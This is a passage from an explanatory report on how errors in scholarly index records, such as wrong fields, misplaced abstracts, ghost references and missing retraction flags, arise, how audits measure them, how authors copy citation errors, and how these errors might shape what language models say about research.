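# How Errors in Bibliographic Records Affect What Language Models Say About Research

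## How records of research are made and how they reach a language model

Bibliographic metadata are the data that describe a publication, including its title, authors, venue, year, identifier, abstract, reference list and retraction status (whether the journal has withdrawn it). A scholarly index is a database of such records. Researchers use these indexes to find papers, universities use them to count citations, and developers now build AI search tools on them.

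A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by predicting what comes next. When people ask these models about research, the answers sometimes cite papers that do not exist. Bibliographic indexes also contain mistakes, including wrong titles, misplaced abstracts and references to nonexistent works. Whether the indexes' mistakes explain the models' mistakes depends on how a record is made, who copies it, and how it gets into an answer.

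### From the publisher to the indexes

An invented article makes the path easier to follow. Suppose Marit Oppdal and Jonas Feld publish "Salt Tolerance in Coastal Barley after Repeated Flooding" in the *Journal of Shore Agriculture* in 2019. (Neither the authors nor the journal exist.)

The publisher registers the article with Crossref, a non-profit organisation with more than 20,000 members and records of over 165 million works. The publisher combines a prefix issued by Crossref with a suffix of its own choosing to make a digital object identifier (DOI), which stays with the article even if it moves to another website. The publisher then sends Crossref the DOI and the article's metadata. It never sends the article itself, according to Crossref's *Content registration*.

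Every later use of the record therefore depends on what the publisher's staff or software entered in its fields. Crossref's *Flies in your metadata (ointment)* lists typical errors such as given names that include "doctor", authors called "Not Available", and volumes numbered "null". The most common pagination error is an article that starts on page 1, probably because the publisher registered it before the issue had page numbers and never corrected the placeholder. Crossref uses page numbers to match references to articles, so a later paper that cites Oppdal and Feld with the correct pages may not be linked to their article.

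Staff at Crossref do not correct such records but pass complaints on to the publisher. Crossref's *Schematron report* describes a weekly automated check that flags suspicious patterns, though it cannot catch every error. One such pattern is a surname ending in "jr", which usually contains a misplaced "Junior" but is occasionally correct.

OpenAlex, a free index run by a non-profit organisation of the same name, picks the record up next. It started from the final edition of the Microsoft Academic Graph, an index that Microsoft discontinued in 2021. According to OpenAlex's *How it's built*, its software also collects records from PubMed (the US index of biomedical research), thousands of university repositories and more than 50 million freely available PDFs. OpenAlex may therefore receive Oppdal and Feld's article several times, from Crossref, a preprint server and Feld's university, and the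 software has to work out that these are one work. According to OpenAlex's *Works Overview*, the software treats records that share an identifier as the same work. If there is no shared identifier, an algorithm compares titles and author names, and it can merge two different works or split one in two.

Even a correct merge involves choices. When a work has several dates, OpenAlex usually chooses the earliest electronic one, according to its *Attributes*. An article that went online in December 2018 and appeared in a 2019 issue can therefore be dated 2018 in OpenAlex and 2019 in bibliographies, though neither date is wrong. Anyone who counts errors has to decide how to treat such cases.

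Errors in publishers' records often pass uncorrected into the databases that reuse those records. In *abstract has some extra illegible characters*, a user, Srivatsa (2025), reported an OpenAlex abstract that began with web-page formatting code, and Bianca Kramer replied that the publisher's Crossref deposit contained the same code. Some errors are deliberate. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, describe work by Besançon and colleagues on "sneaked" references, which a publisher adds to the Crossref record although the article does not contain them. These made up at least 9% of the references the team analysed in three journals from one publisher, and they spread to the platforms that reuse Crossref's data.

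Other errors begin in the index. OpenAlex's *Data update (repository source attribution fix)* (2026) announced corrections to 44 million works. Many had no source, and others had the wrong one because the matching software could not distinguish between institutions sharing a hosting platform.

Semantic Scholar, which the Allen Institute for AI launched in 2015, draws on more than 50 sources. These typically supply little beyond a title, author names, a venue and a date, according to *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023). Software must extract the rest, including the reference list, from the PDF. A PDF is a set of instructions for placing characters on a page, so the software must infer where words begin, which lines form the abstract and where one reference stops and the next starts. Kinney and colleagues call this difficult and error-prone.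 The software then tries to match each reference to a paper by approximately comparing titles and authors.

Approximate matching can give a false reference a real target. Lo, Wang and colleagues (2019) spell out a rule of this kind in *S2ORC*, which presents a collection of 81.1 million papers that they built from Semantic Scholar's data. Their software strips spaces, capitals and punctuation from two titles, cuts each title into overlapping runs of three characters, and computes

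$$S = \frac{2JC}{J+C}$$

where $J$ is the number of runs the titles share divided by the number of different runs in both together, and $C$ is the number they share divided by the number in the title with fewer runs. The highest-scoring paper above 0.8 gets the link.

Suppose somebody cites "Salt Tolerance in Coastal Rye after Repeated Flooding", which does not exist. The rye title has 44 runs and the barley title has 47, and they share 39 of the 52 distinct runs. So $J = 0.75$, $C \approx 0.89$ and $S \approx 0.81$, and the reference is recorded as a citation of the barley paper. Semantic Scholar's own matching, as Kinney and colleagues describe it, also compares authors, but that would not prevent the error if the rye reference carried Oppdal and Feld's names.

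When a reference matches no paper, OpenAlex drops it, according to OpenAlex's *Citations*. Semantic Scholar also appears to show only matched references, the librarian Aaron Tay writes in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. Google Scholar may instead create an entry labelled "citation", which its *Search Help* defines as an article that other articles refer to but that Google has not found online. Such an entry may come from an old printed book, a typing error or a reference to something that does not exist. Tay examined an entry for a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, though Tay thought those papers so poor that he doubted even their dates.

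Google Scholar also extracts metadata in its own way, by reading hidden tags in a web page that give the title, author and date. If there are no tags, it relies on the page's layout, and its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* ask for the title to be the largest text at the top of the page. If the *Journal of Shore Agriculture* prints its own name in bigger type than the title of Oppdal and Feld's article, Google Scholar may record the journal's name as the article's title. The website's owner has to supply the correction, which usually takes six to nine months to appear and can take years for very large sites.

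Authors then reuse these records in their own papers. Many keep their references in a reference manager, a program that stores records and formats them into a bibliography, and a button under each Google Scholar result exports the record to one. infoDOCKET's *Testing Google Scholar Bibliographic Data* (2018) reports that David Zeitlyn and Megan Beardmore-Herd of Oxford tested these exports and found good data for journal articles and conference papers, but often wrong or incomplete data for books and edited collections. Reference managers also use records from Crossref. The makers of Edifix, a tool that corrects reference lists, trust those records less than PubMed's. Inera's *Why is Edifix warning me about data mismatches with Crossref* explains that the tool tends to show a warning where Crossref's record differs from the author's reference. When the paper is finished, its publisher may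 deposit the paper's reference list with Crossref, and the indexes collect it again.

### Four kinds of error

Oppdal and Feld's article could suffer from each of these:

1. A wrong field. The record gives the year as 2016, or leaves out Feld. The work is real and a detail is false.
2. Text that is not the paper's abstract. The abstract field holds "We use cookies to improve your experience", which a crawler copied from the publisher's page. *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues* (2026) gives the overall rate of faulty abstracts in its title; cookie banners and stray citation strings are among its examples.
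3. A false reference, which comes in two forms. A miscitation misdescribes a real work: a later paper cites Oppdal and Feld for the claim that barley never recovers from flooding, when they found that it does. A ghost reference points to a work that does not exist, whoever or whatever produced it. The paper on rye is one, and because somebody could assemble it from parts of a real publication it is also a chimeric reference.
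4. A missing retraction flag. The journal retracts the article in 2022 and the index still lists it as sound. OpenAlex takes its flag from the Retraction Watch database, so a retraction that is absent there is absent from OpenAlex. Some publishers also alter an article in place without issuing a notice, a practice that Crossref's *Registering updates* discourages because it obscures the record.

Abstracts and retraction statuses are metadata, so a cookie banner recorded in place of an abstract and a missing retraction flag are both metadata errors. They deserve separate treatment because they misrepresent different things about a paper. A wrong author or date misrepresents who wrote it or when, a wrong abstract misrepresents what it found, and a missing retraction flag misrepresents whether it still stands.

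A model belief is what a language model consistently asserts about a paper when asked: whether it exists, who wrote it, what it found and whether it still stands. The term does not imply that the model has an inner life. Citation hallucination is a narrower term for a model's output of a ghost reference, or of a real work with wrong details. It describes the output, whatever the cause, so it applies even when a model faithfully copies "2016" from a bad record. It does not cover citing the real barley paper for a claim that is not in it, which is a miscitation, or what Tay calls "citation unfaithfulness".

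### Two routes into an answer

An error can reach a model during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Developers run a very large body of text through the model and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it predicts the text better. Afterwards the model has no copy of the text to consult, so it uses those numbers to reconstruct whatever it can state about Oppdal and Feld.

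Scholarly records do end up in the text used to train language models. Lo and colleagues pretrained a language model on S2ORC, and Kramer (2024), in *Blogpost comparing abstract coverage in Crossref and OpenAlex*, names training data for language models as an important new use of scientific abstracts. When sources disagree, S2ORC uses the publisher's value if there is one, even if it contains a typing error and every other source is correct. Where the publisher's data are incomplete, S2ORC uses the value that most sources give, even if it is an error they copied from one another. It falls back on the PDF only when no publisher gives a title and authors. Lo and colleagues' model labels scientific text and does not chat, so it shows that records can reach a language model this way, but not how much of a present-day chatbot's knowledge came from them. A wrong reference can also reach the training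 text without passing through an index, in the bibliography of a paper included there.

The other route is retrieval, in which the system looks up documents while answering and places them in the model's input. Webster (2026), in *Scholarly AI Search Shortcomings and the Need for Better Metadata*, observes that AI tools for scholarly search rely heavily on OpenAlex, Crossref, Semantic Scholar, PubMed and the preprint server arXiv, and that they often have access to little more than titles and abstracts. If the abstract field contains the text of a cookie banner instead of the abstract, the tool may have only the title to use.

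Tay describes one design that prevents ghost references almost entirely. The database attaches an identifier to every passage, and the model cites passages only by identifier. An ordinary program then checks that each identifier exists and replaces it with the stored citation. Because the model doesn't write the citation itself, it can't invent an author, but it also can't correct errors in the index, so a wrong year there will appear in the answer.

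Searching the open web offers no such protection. Late in 2025, Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the ghost reference with 43 citations. It answered that the paper existed and pointed to a page that had cited the ghost reference. Whether the paid version identified the reference as fake depended on the prompt.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

Suppose a chatbot cites "Oppdal and Feld (2018), Salt Tolerance in Coastal Rye after Repeated Flooding". Why?

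The model may be repeating an error from its pretraining data. If so, the reference should match, down to the wrong year, one published before the training text was collected. The model should also give it again when the user rephrases the question, and it should repeat errors with many copies in the training text more often than errors with one. Tay thinks this explanation is unlikely because such errors make up a tiny fraction of the training data, though he knows of no direct test. But that fraction may be the wrong measure, because a false reference competes with other text about the same paper, and a ghost reference with 43 copies has no correct version to compete with. Whether 43 copies are enough would have to be tested. Tay suggests checking whether ghost references from before the chatbot era appear in model output more often than expected from their frequency in the literature.

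The training text may instead have mentioned the relevant papers too rarely for the model to learn their details, so the model produced likely ones. Learning theory has a formal version of this argument for facts that appear exactly once in the training text. In that case, the citations should match no earlier source but look plausible, with real surnames, a title in the field's usual phrasing, and a suitable journal. The details should change from one attempt to the next, and the model should cite famous papers correctly far more often than obscure ones. If this is the main cause, even error-free indexes would barely reduce the problem.

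The remaining possibility is that the model looked up a contaminated record. In that case, the false details should match a document the system retrieved, which a search log would show. Correcting the record or turning off retrieval should remove them, although a different error may take their place. Unrelated models that search the same index should make the same mistake.

These predictions overlap. An exact match with a published error fits both repetition and look-up, and the clearest way to separate them is to ask again without retrieval. The published error may also have come from a model. A model invents the rye paper, a careless author cites it, an index or web page picks up the citation, and a later search finds that copy and mistakes it for the source. So a match supports repetition only if the published error is older than the model's training text. Failure to find a match is even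 weaker evidence, since a search can cover only text that outsiders can inspect. One cause can also lead to another, because a reference that one model made up to fill a gap in 2023 may be on a page that another model reads in 2026.

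## Audits of scholarly indexes: how often titles, abstracts and other fields are wrong

A chatbot can repeat an index's mistakes, so their number and kind matter. Researchers estimate both through audits, in which they compare each field in a sample of records with a more trusted source and count the mismatches.

Auditors check records against a reference standard, a source they trust more, and every choice of standard has a drawback. An auditor who opens Oppdal and Feld's barley article on the journal's website can check every field of its record, but reading is slow, and such audits often cover only dozens of records. Comparing OpenAlex with Web of Science, a commercial index, covers millions of records at once. But a mismatch doesn't show which index is wrong, and if both took the wrong year, 2016, from the publisher, there is no mismatch. An auditor can also read the stored text and judge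 whether it looks like an abstract. This doesn't require the article, but it can't catch a well-formed abstract that belongs to another paper.

The sample matters at least as much as the standard. The easiest fault to count, an empty abstract field, shows by how much.

### Records without an abstract

Czuma (2026), in *Invisible to humans, visible to machines*, randomly sampled 4,000 English-language research articles from 2024 in PubMed Central, a US archive of full-text biomedical papers. OpenAlex lacked an abstract for 0.6% of them. Borrego and Urbano queried all of OpenAlex in November 2025 and found no abstract in 40% of its 271 million records.

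Other counts vary just as widely. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (Culbert, Hobert and colleagues, 2024) covered only publications that OpenAlex shares with Web of Science and with Scopus, Elsevier's commercial index. *More open abstracts?* (Kramer, 2024) covered recent journal articles with a Crossref DOI, and *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck, 2024) covered journals based in Africa. Two other teams encountered the gap because they needed the text for *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) and *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025).

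| Count | Records | Date of OpenAlex data | No abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czuma | Open-access biomedical articles in English, 2024 | June 2026 | 0.6% |
| Culbert and colleagues | Journal items in all three indexes, 2015–2022 | August 2023 | 13% |
| Kramer | Journal articles with a Crossref DOI, 2022–2024 | October 2024 | 17% |
| Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck | Articles in African journals, 1996–2022 | November 2023 | 28% |
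| Borrego and Urbano | All works in the standard version | November 2025 | 40% |
| *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* | English-language journal records, 2021–2025 | May 2025 | 41% |
| *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* | All works (no English abstract) | May 2024 | 45.5% |

Some of these records are for items that never had an abstract, such as tables of contents and advertisements, which OpenAlex also indexes. Others have an abstract in a language other than English. Many more lack one because publishers withhold it. Crossref had abstracts for only 75% of the 4,000 papers Czuma sampled. It had them for every sampled paper from several open-access publishers, but for none of the 360 from Elsevier or the 105 from the American Chemical Society.

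The date matters too. According to Kramer, OpenAlex removed the abstracts of Springer Nature's paywalled articles in November 2022, and Elsevier's seem to have gone the same way in November 2024, at a cost of up to 11.5 million abstracts. That is probably one reason why the 2025 count of journal records is three times as high as Culbert and colleagues' figure. (The two counts also admit different kinds of document, so the comparison is rough.)

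Empty fields skew what a retrieval tool can read towards the findings of open-access papers, though they can't give a model false information.

### Abstract fields with something else in them

An abstract field may contain text that isn't an abstract. For *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues*, Seorin Kim, Vincent Holst and Vincent Ginis randomly sampled 10,000 records from OpenAlex's November 2025 data. They included only English-language journal articles from 1900 to 2025 that had text in the abstract field, at least one citation and no retraction flag.

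Two people and two AI systems, one running on Claude Opus 4.6 and the other on GPT-5.4, independently judged whether each of the first 1,000 texts was "a complete and meaningful scientific abstract". One person rejected 6.8% and the other 23.1%. Claude rejected 12.4% and GPT-5.4 6.1%.

The two people gave the same verdict on 83.5% of the texts, which sounds respectable. But most abstracts are fine, so two raters who accepted nearly everything without reading it would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

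$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rejects. For these two people $p_e = 0.068 \times 0.231 + 0.932 \times 0.769 \approx 0.73$, so $\kappa \approx 0.38$, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The more lenient person agreed much more with GPT-5.4 ($\kappa = 0.81$) than with the other person.

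The two people voted differently on 165 texts, and the stricter one rejected 164 of those. They seem to have largely agreed about which abstracts were worse, but differed on how bad an abstract had to be before they rejected it.

They then discussed all 196 texts on which the four annotators had disagreed, and wrote down rules. A short abstract passes if it conveys both a method and a result. Case reports pass regardless of structure, and sound abstracts pass even if they contain leftover web formatting. Under these rules, the agreed rate for the first 1,000 texts was 12.8%. Without the discussion, the published rate could have been as low as one in fifteen or as high as nearly one in four, depending on which annotator did the work.

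Finally, Claude applied the rules to all 10,000 records and rejected 1,205 (12%). On the first 1,000, it matched the agreed human verdict 96% of the time, wrongly rejecting 30 texts and wrongly accepting 10. If it erred at the same rates throughout, the share that people would reject is nearer 10%. That correction is uncertain because Kim and colleagues tested the rules on the same texts they had derived them from. A range of 10% to 13% is about as precise as the evidence allows.

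The rejected records fall into seven types:

| What the field held | Records | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little content | 353 | 29% | Cancer recurrence rates, with no mention of the disease or the treatment |
| Citation strings or repository data | 185 | 15% | An upload log with a file name and a checksum |
| Another part of the paper | 167 | 14% | The opening anecdote of an essay on language teaching |
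| Web page text | 150 | 12% | Menus and buttons from a chemistry publisher's site |
| A truncated abstract | 139 | 12% | A text that stops mid-phrase after 184 characters |
| A placeholder | 109 | 9% | The same description of an abstracting service, repeated across thousands of records |
| Another kind of document | 102 | 8% | An apology for reversing two authors' names |

Older records are much worse. Claude rejected 20.5% of the abstracts from before 2000, 11.8% for 2000–2009, 10.8% for 2010–2019 and 6.5% for 2020–2025, and the human verdicts on the first 1,000 show nearly the same trend. Before 2000 the most common failure is scraped web text, whereas since 2010 conclusions on their own and other fragments make up more than 40% of failures. Kim and colleagues suspect that some records from PubMed keep only the conclusion of a structured abstract. They also suspect a limit in the software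 that collects the texts, because many truncated ones stop at exactly 200 characters.

They call 12% a lower bound, arguing that uncited, non-English and very recent records probably fare worse. That is plausible for uncited and non-English records, though they sampled neither. But their own trend suggests that very recent records fare better.

Most of the harm from these failures is that the real abstract is missing. Very few of them would give a model false information about a paper, since text such as a checksum or a cookie banner contains no claims about the paper's subject. A conclusion without the rest of the abstract isn't false, but a model given "recurrence was 17%" without the name of the disease may attach the figure to the wrong one.

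The annotators could miss a text that reads like a good abstract but isn't the paper's own, because they were asked only whether it is a good abstract. Liu, Öztürk and Labbé, in *Science Journal Abstracts Misregistered in the Crossref Database*, found errors of this kind. They were studying citations in *The Lancet*, *Cell* and *Joule*, and fetched the abstracts of the cited papers mainly from Crossref. For many papers in *Science*, the abstract field held a different passage that introduces the article and cites it. For many in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), it held the "Significance" section, a short statement that the journal prints in addition to the abstract.

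Liu and colleagues wrote a script to find such cases by searching for "et al" in the *Science* abstracts and "Significance" at the start of the PNAS ones. It flagged 402 of 821 *Science* abstracts, of which a manual check confirmed 400 (49%), and 243 of 669 PNAS abstracts (36%). The true counts may be higher, because the script would miss a misplaced passage that lacked the string. The sample contains only papers that three journals cited, so the rates for everything in *Science* or PNAS could be higher or lower.

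For the *Science* papers they also collected the correct abstracts and measured how close in meaning each was to the recorded text. They used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A score of 1 means the lists are the same. The scores ran from 0.58 to 0.99 with an average of 0.83, so an automatic check that flags only dissimilar texts would miss most of these errors. The similarity also limits the harm, because the recorded text still summarises the right paper. A model that learned from it would probably get the finding roughly right, though not in the authors' words.

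Czuma's audit used a stricter reference standard, the publisher's full text, and examined individual characters. PubMed had replaced curly quotation marks and long dashes with their plain keyboard versions in over 99% of the abstracts that had them. OpenAlex had lost every special space because it stores an abstract as a list of words and their positions, without the characters between them. Greek letters and mathematical symbols, on which meaning often depends, survived in at least 95% of the abstracts that had them in each of PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. None of these differences changes what a paper appears to have found, but they matter to anyone who searches training text for exact copies of an index's wording, because the characters in an abstract depend on which index supplied it.

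### Titles, years, authors and document types

For the other fields, the largest audit covers 6.6 million publications from 2021 to 2023 that are in both OpenAlex and Web of Science. In *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*, Mongeon, Hare and colleagues (2025) counted the disagreements between the two indexes and checked random samples of them against the articles to find out which index was right.

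OpenAlex does worst on document type. It classifies 303,582 records as articles or reviews that Web of Science classifies as something else, most often an editorial or a book review. The team checked 645 of these by hand and found OpenAlex wrong in 603, which extrapolates to about 4.3% of all shared records. The opposite disagreement is rare, and the same calculation puts Web of Science's errors at about 0.1%. The hand check depends on judgement, however. A conference version of the work, *Investigating Document Type Discrepancies Between OpenAlex and the Web of Science*, put the share of true errors among OpenAlex's cases at 87% rather than 93%, mainly because the team had accepted more of the editorials as articles.

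Web of Science and OpenAlex disagree on publication year far more often, in 8.1% of articles and reviews, mostly because one gives the online date and the other the issue date. In four out of five of these cases, the Web of Science year is later by exactly one. Clear errors were rare, and most were OpenAlex records whose year differed from Web of Science's by several years. Among sampled articles that OpenAlex dates two or three years later than Web of Science, half had an OpenAlex year that the team could not find on the article's web page or in its PDF. A chatbot whose publication year is off by one has therefore not necessarily made or repeated an error.

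Author counts differ between OpenAlex and Web of Science in only 1.2% of articles and reviews. About half of the checked cases involve research groups, which the two indexes count differently. In the 127 checked cases without a group, OpenAlex, which is free, had the right number 95 times and Web of Science 32 times.

This comparison treats a publisher's mistake as correct if both indexes have copied it. It therefore misses the most widespread errors, which are also the ones most likely to appear many times in a model's training data.

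These rates also depend on which records are sampled. Doğan and Sezen (2026), in *OpenAlex in focus*, checked 6,640 records on open peer review, the practice of publishing reviewers' reports or names, by hand. The document type was wrong in 43% of them, ten times the rate for the records that OpenAlex shares with Web of Science. An experiment by Borrego and Urbano suggests how a topic can raise the error rate. They searched OpenAlex for works with "new editor in chief" in the title, which are nearly always editorials, and found that it classified 74% of the results as articles.

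Hardly anyone has checked titles directly. Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck compared 60 records of articles in African journals with the articles themselves and found every title correct. That result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%.

### Journals that the commercial indexes leave out

OpenAlex covers 97% of the African-journal publications with a DOI in Scopus or Web of Science, and several hundred thousand more that neither contains. Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck drew those 60 records at random, 30 from the shared group and 30 from the group found only in OpenAlex.

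Abstracts were fully correct in 28 of the 30 shared records but in only 12 of the other 30. Of the remaining 18, 12 had no abstract and six had text that didn't match, usually the right abstract with author names or keywords mixed in. With only 30 records in each group, the rate for the second group could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%, but even 58% is far below the 93% found for shared records. Years were right in all 30 shared records and in 26 of the others.

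The two groups of records also differed in their references, though less sharply. The shared records lacked 30% of their references on average, and the OpenAlex-only records lacked 57%. This is partly because OpenAlex stores only references to works that it indexes, but about four in ten of the missing references were to indexed works that OpenAlex had failed to match. False references were much rarer than missing ones. Two of the 30 OpenAlex-only records listed references unrelated to the article.

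Records of Chinese-language articles are worse. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAlex with the Chinese database Wanfang Data, its reference standard, for the 1,987 journals on Peking University Library's list of core Chinese-language journals. OpenAlex covered 37% of the journals and, for those, had 24% as many articles as Wanfang. The study paired 1.39 million OpenAlex records with Wanfang's and compared their fields. The year was right in 98% of the records and the number of authors in 40%. Only 6% of the records had any references, and the number of references was right in 5% of those.

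The author error arises because many of the records came from the English version of CNKI, China's largest bibliographic database, and most of these list only the first author. Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, also found co-authors missing from CNKI records. Because the error is so regular, it would make a good test of whether chatbots repeat what indexes contain. If a chatbot names only one author for a Chinese paper with five, its answer matches the index record rather than the paper.

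Language labels look even worse, partly because OpenAlex infers the language from the title and abstract, which Chinese journals often supply in English. The label then matches the text in the record but not the language of the paper. All of the journals in Zhang and colleagues' sample publish in Chinese, but OpenAlex labelled 92% of their articles English. Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 papers from CNKI with an English label and found that 99% were in Chinese. *Evaluating the linguistic coverage of OpenAlex*, a broader hand check of 6,836 articles by Céspedes and colleagues, found that about 15% of the labels were wrong. OpenAlex has since improved its language detection, according to Zhang and colleagues.

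### The reply from OpenAlex

In response to doubts about its accuracy, OpenAlex says on its help pages that its metadata is comparable in quality to that of other major databases for works that appear in all of them. It cites Culbert and colleagues as evidence.

The study by Culbert and colleagues supports a narrower claim. They compared 16.8 million publications from 2015 to 2022 that OpenAlex, Web of Science and Scopus all contain. OpenAlex had an average of 34.9 references per publication to works within its own index, which is comparable to the 33.4 in each of the others. It had abstracts for 87% of the publications, compared with more than 92% in the other two. They counted whether fields were filled but did not check the contents against the papers, and they name this lack of ground truth as a basic limitation.

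They found at least one ORCID iD, an identifier that distinguishes authors with similar names, for 92% of articles in OpenAlex, 32% in Scopus and 16% in Web of Science. But OpenAlex's software had merged different authors too readily, linking some people with Chinese names to more than 10,000 publications. These errors count in OpenAlex's favour when a comparison only counts filled fields.

The 28 correct abstracts out of 30 suggest that the reply holds up fairly well where researchers opened the papers. But the shared publications are only 22% of OpenAlex's records for those years, and the main reason to use OpenAlex is the other 78%. Culbert and colleagues recommend using OpenAlex with caution because its data change so much from one release to the next.

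Such changes also affect papers in prominent journals. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, found 6.8% fewer links between German institutions and papers in top journals in OpenAlex than in Scopus. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, compared more than 13 million articles before and after OpenAlex moved to a new system in November 2025. Jahn reported in a message to OpenAlex's user group that only around 6% of Elsevier's articles from 2025 still listed the authors' institutions. Jahn attributes this mainly to what publishers deposit with Crossref, and partly to the move itself. The results again depend on the sample. In the biomedical set behind *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025), which stops at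 papers accepted in 2024, only 2.8% of first authors lacked an institution.

OpenAlex also says that analyses repeated across databases give largely identical results, and that three university rankings now use its data. This is a good defence of using the data for rankings, where errors in single records tend to average out over thousands of papers, but a weaker one for a chatbot, because an answer about Oppdal and Feld depends on one record.

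### What the rates mean for language models

These audits used language models only as annotators. Kim and colleagues used Claude to sort abstracts, and Czuma used a smaller Claude model to check lost characters. None of the audits tested what models say about a paper, so they don't show how often a faulty record leads to a faulty answer.

These audits also provide little evidence about ghost references. They start with records of publications and check whether the details are right. Several include only records that have a DOI or appear in a second index, and a work that doesn't exist will rarely meet either condition.

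The audits do show which papers have the worst records: old ones, Chinese ones and those in journals that Scopus and Web of Science leave out. If chatbots repeat what indexes contain, their mistakes should be concentrated among these papers. But other texts also rarely mention these papers, so a model that was only guessing would make mistakes about the same ones.

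## Studies of copying: how wrong references spread from paper to paper

One wrong record probably has little effect on a language model, but an error that dozens of authors copy into their own papers might have more. Audits of indexes can't show how often authors copy errors, because they check each record separately. Other researchers have followed individual errors from paper to paper.

### What identical misprints reveal

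Suppose Oppdal and Feld's barley article starts on page 1143, but somebody cites it as starting on page 1413. If twenty later papers also give 1413, most of their authors probably copied the reference from another paper, since few people would make the same mistake independently.

In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used this idea to estimate how many citers copy their references. Misprints are rare, so they needed a paper with many citations, and they chose a 1973 physics article by Kosterlitz and Thouless that had about 4,300. The volume, page or year was wrong in 196 of those citations, but there were only 45 different errors, and one of them appeared 78 times.

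The simplest estimate treats the first appearance of each error as a mistake by someone who had looked at the article, and every repeat as a copy. By that estimate, at most 45 of the 196 citers, or 23%, were readers. Simkin and Roychowdhury use "reader" broadly, to mean anyone who took the details from the article or a trusted database.

People who copy a reference can also mistype it, so some of those 45 were probably not readers either. To allow for this, Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model. Each new citer finds the article in the reference list of an earlier paper. With probability $R$ the citer checks the original, and otherwise copies the reference as it stands. Either way, the citer makes a new misprint with probability $M$. After $N$ citations there are about $D = NM$ different misprints. If $T$ is the total number of citations with a misprint, the next citation adds to it with probability

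$$M + (1-R)(1-M)\frac{T}{N}$$

The first term covers new misprints and the second covers faithful copies of old ones. Once the share $T/N$ has settled, it equals this probability, and solving for $R$ gives

$$R = \frac{D}{T} \times \frac{N-T}{N-D} = \frac{45}{196} \times \frac{4104}{4255} \approx 0.22$$

In fact the share would still have been rising after 4,300 citations, because the earliest citations were presumably correct and misprints took time to build up. Allowing for this gives 0.17.

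In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury repeated the exercise for twelve famous physics papers. Their counts add up to 914 misprints in about 17,900 citations, or 5%. The estimates of $R$ for single papers ranged from 10% to 49%, and a joint estimate for all twelve was 18%. They concluded that authors copy 70% to 90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

Critics objected that some misprints are more likely than others, so two people could easily make the same one. The first paper had dismissed this by counting 10,000 possible misprints of a four-digit page number, but there are only 36 if a single digit is wrong. The follow-up gives a better answer. If a typical reference has about 50 likely misprints, each should appear about four times among the 196 misprints, but one appeared 78 times. Chance would explain that only if about 40% of all misprints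 took the same form. Some repeats do come from the same people citing the article again, but removing 39 of these only raises the simple estimate from 23% to 29%.

A shared database is a more serious problem for the method. If a database has the wrong page number, everyone who exports the record to a reference manager gets the same misprint, and the method counts them all as copiers, even those who have read the article closely. A database can also introduce misprints that no author made. Simkin and Roychowdhury looked up 88 supposedly misprinted citations in the citing articles and found that 16 were correct there, so those 16 errors were in the citation database they had used for their counts.

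Their inference that people who copy a reference haven't read the paper is also weak. Somebody who read the article years ago may still paste the reference from a colleague's paper. The 18% figure applies only to very famous papers. The first people to cite a paper have no earlier reference to copy, so the same model implies that about four in ten of those who cite a paper with ten citations have read it.

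These objections matter little for language models, because the training text contains a wrong page number many times whether authors copied it from each other or from a database. But the correct details of the Kosterlitz and Thouless article still appear more than 50 times as often as its most common misprint. If a model learns whichever version appears most often, copying on this scale would rarely teach it a wrong page number.

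Copying can also mix up two papers. In some of the misprinted references, only the page number was wrong, but it was completely different from the correct one. Simkin and Roychowdhury suspect that the citer's eye had slipped to the neighbouring entry in the list. The resulting reference still points to a real work, but it is a minor version of a chimeric reference, made by a person.

### Claims that the cited paper doesn't make

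Authors copy wording as well as page numbers. Simkin and Roychowdhury recount a case that Hoerman and Nowicke studied, in which two authors made three mistakes when quoting a passage from a book by Ortega. Seven later papers cited those two authors and quoted the same passage, and six of them repeated all three mistakes.

Miscitations are harder to count than misprints, because somebody has to read both the citing and the cited paper. Medical researchers have been counting them since 1985. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 of these studies, covering 32,074 "quotations". A quotation here is any statement with a reference attached, whether or not it repeats the source's words.

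In most of the studies, two people independently compared each statement with its source. They called an error major if the source did not support the claim at all. For example, one paper stated that a type of memory stays intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. They called an error minor if it got a detail wrong, such as "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Seven studies reported how well their raters agreed, with an average kappa of 0.73. The kappa was 0.38 for the two people who judged OpenAlex abstracts before they had agreed on rules.

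Overall, 16.9% of the statements were wrong in some way and 8.0% had a major error. The larger figure includes secondary quotations, where an author cites a review for a finding instead of the original study. Many of those statements are true, so the 8.0% is a better guide to how much false information the references contain.

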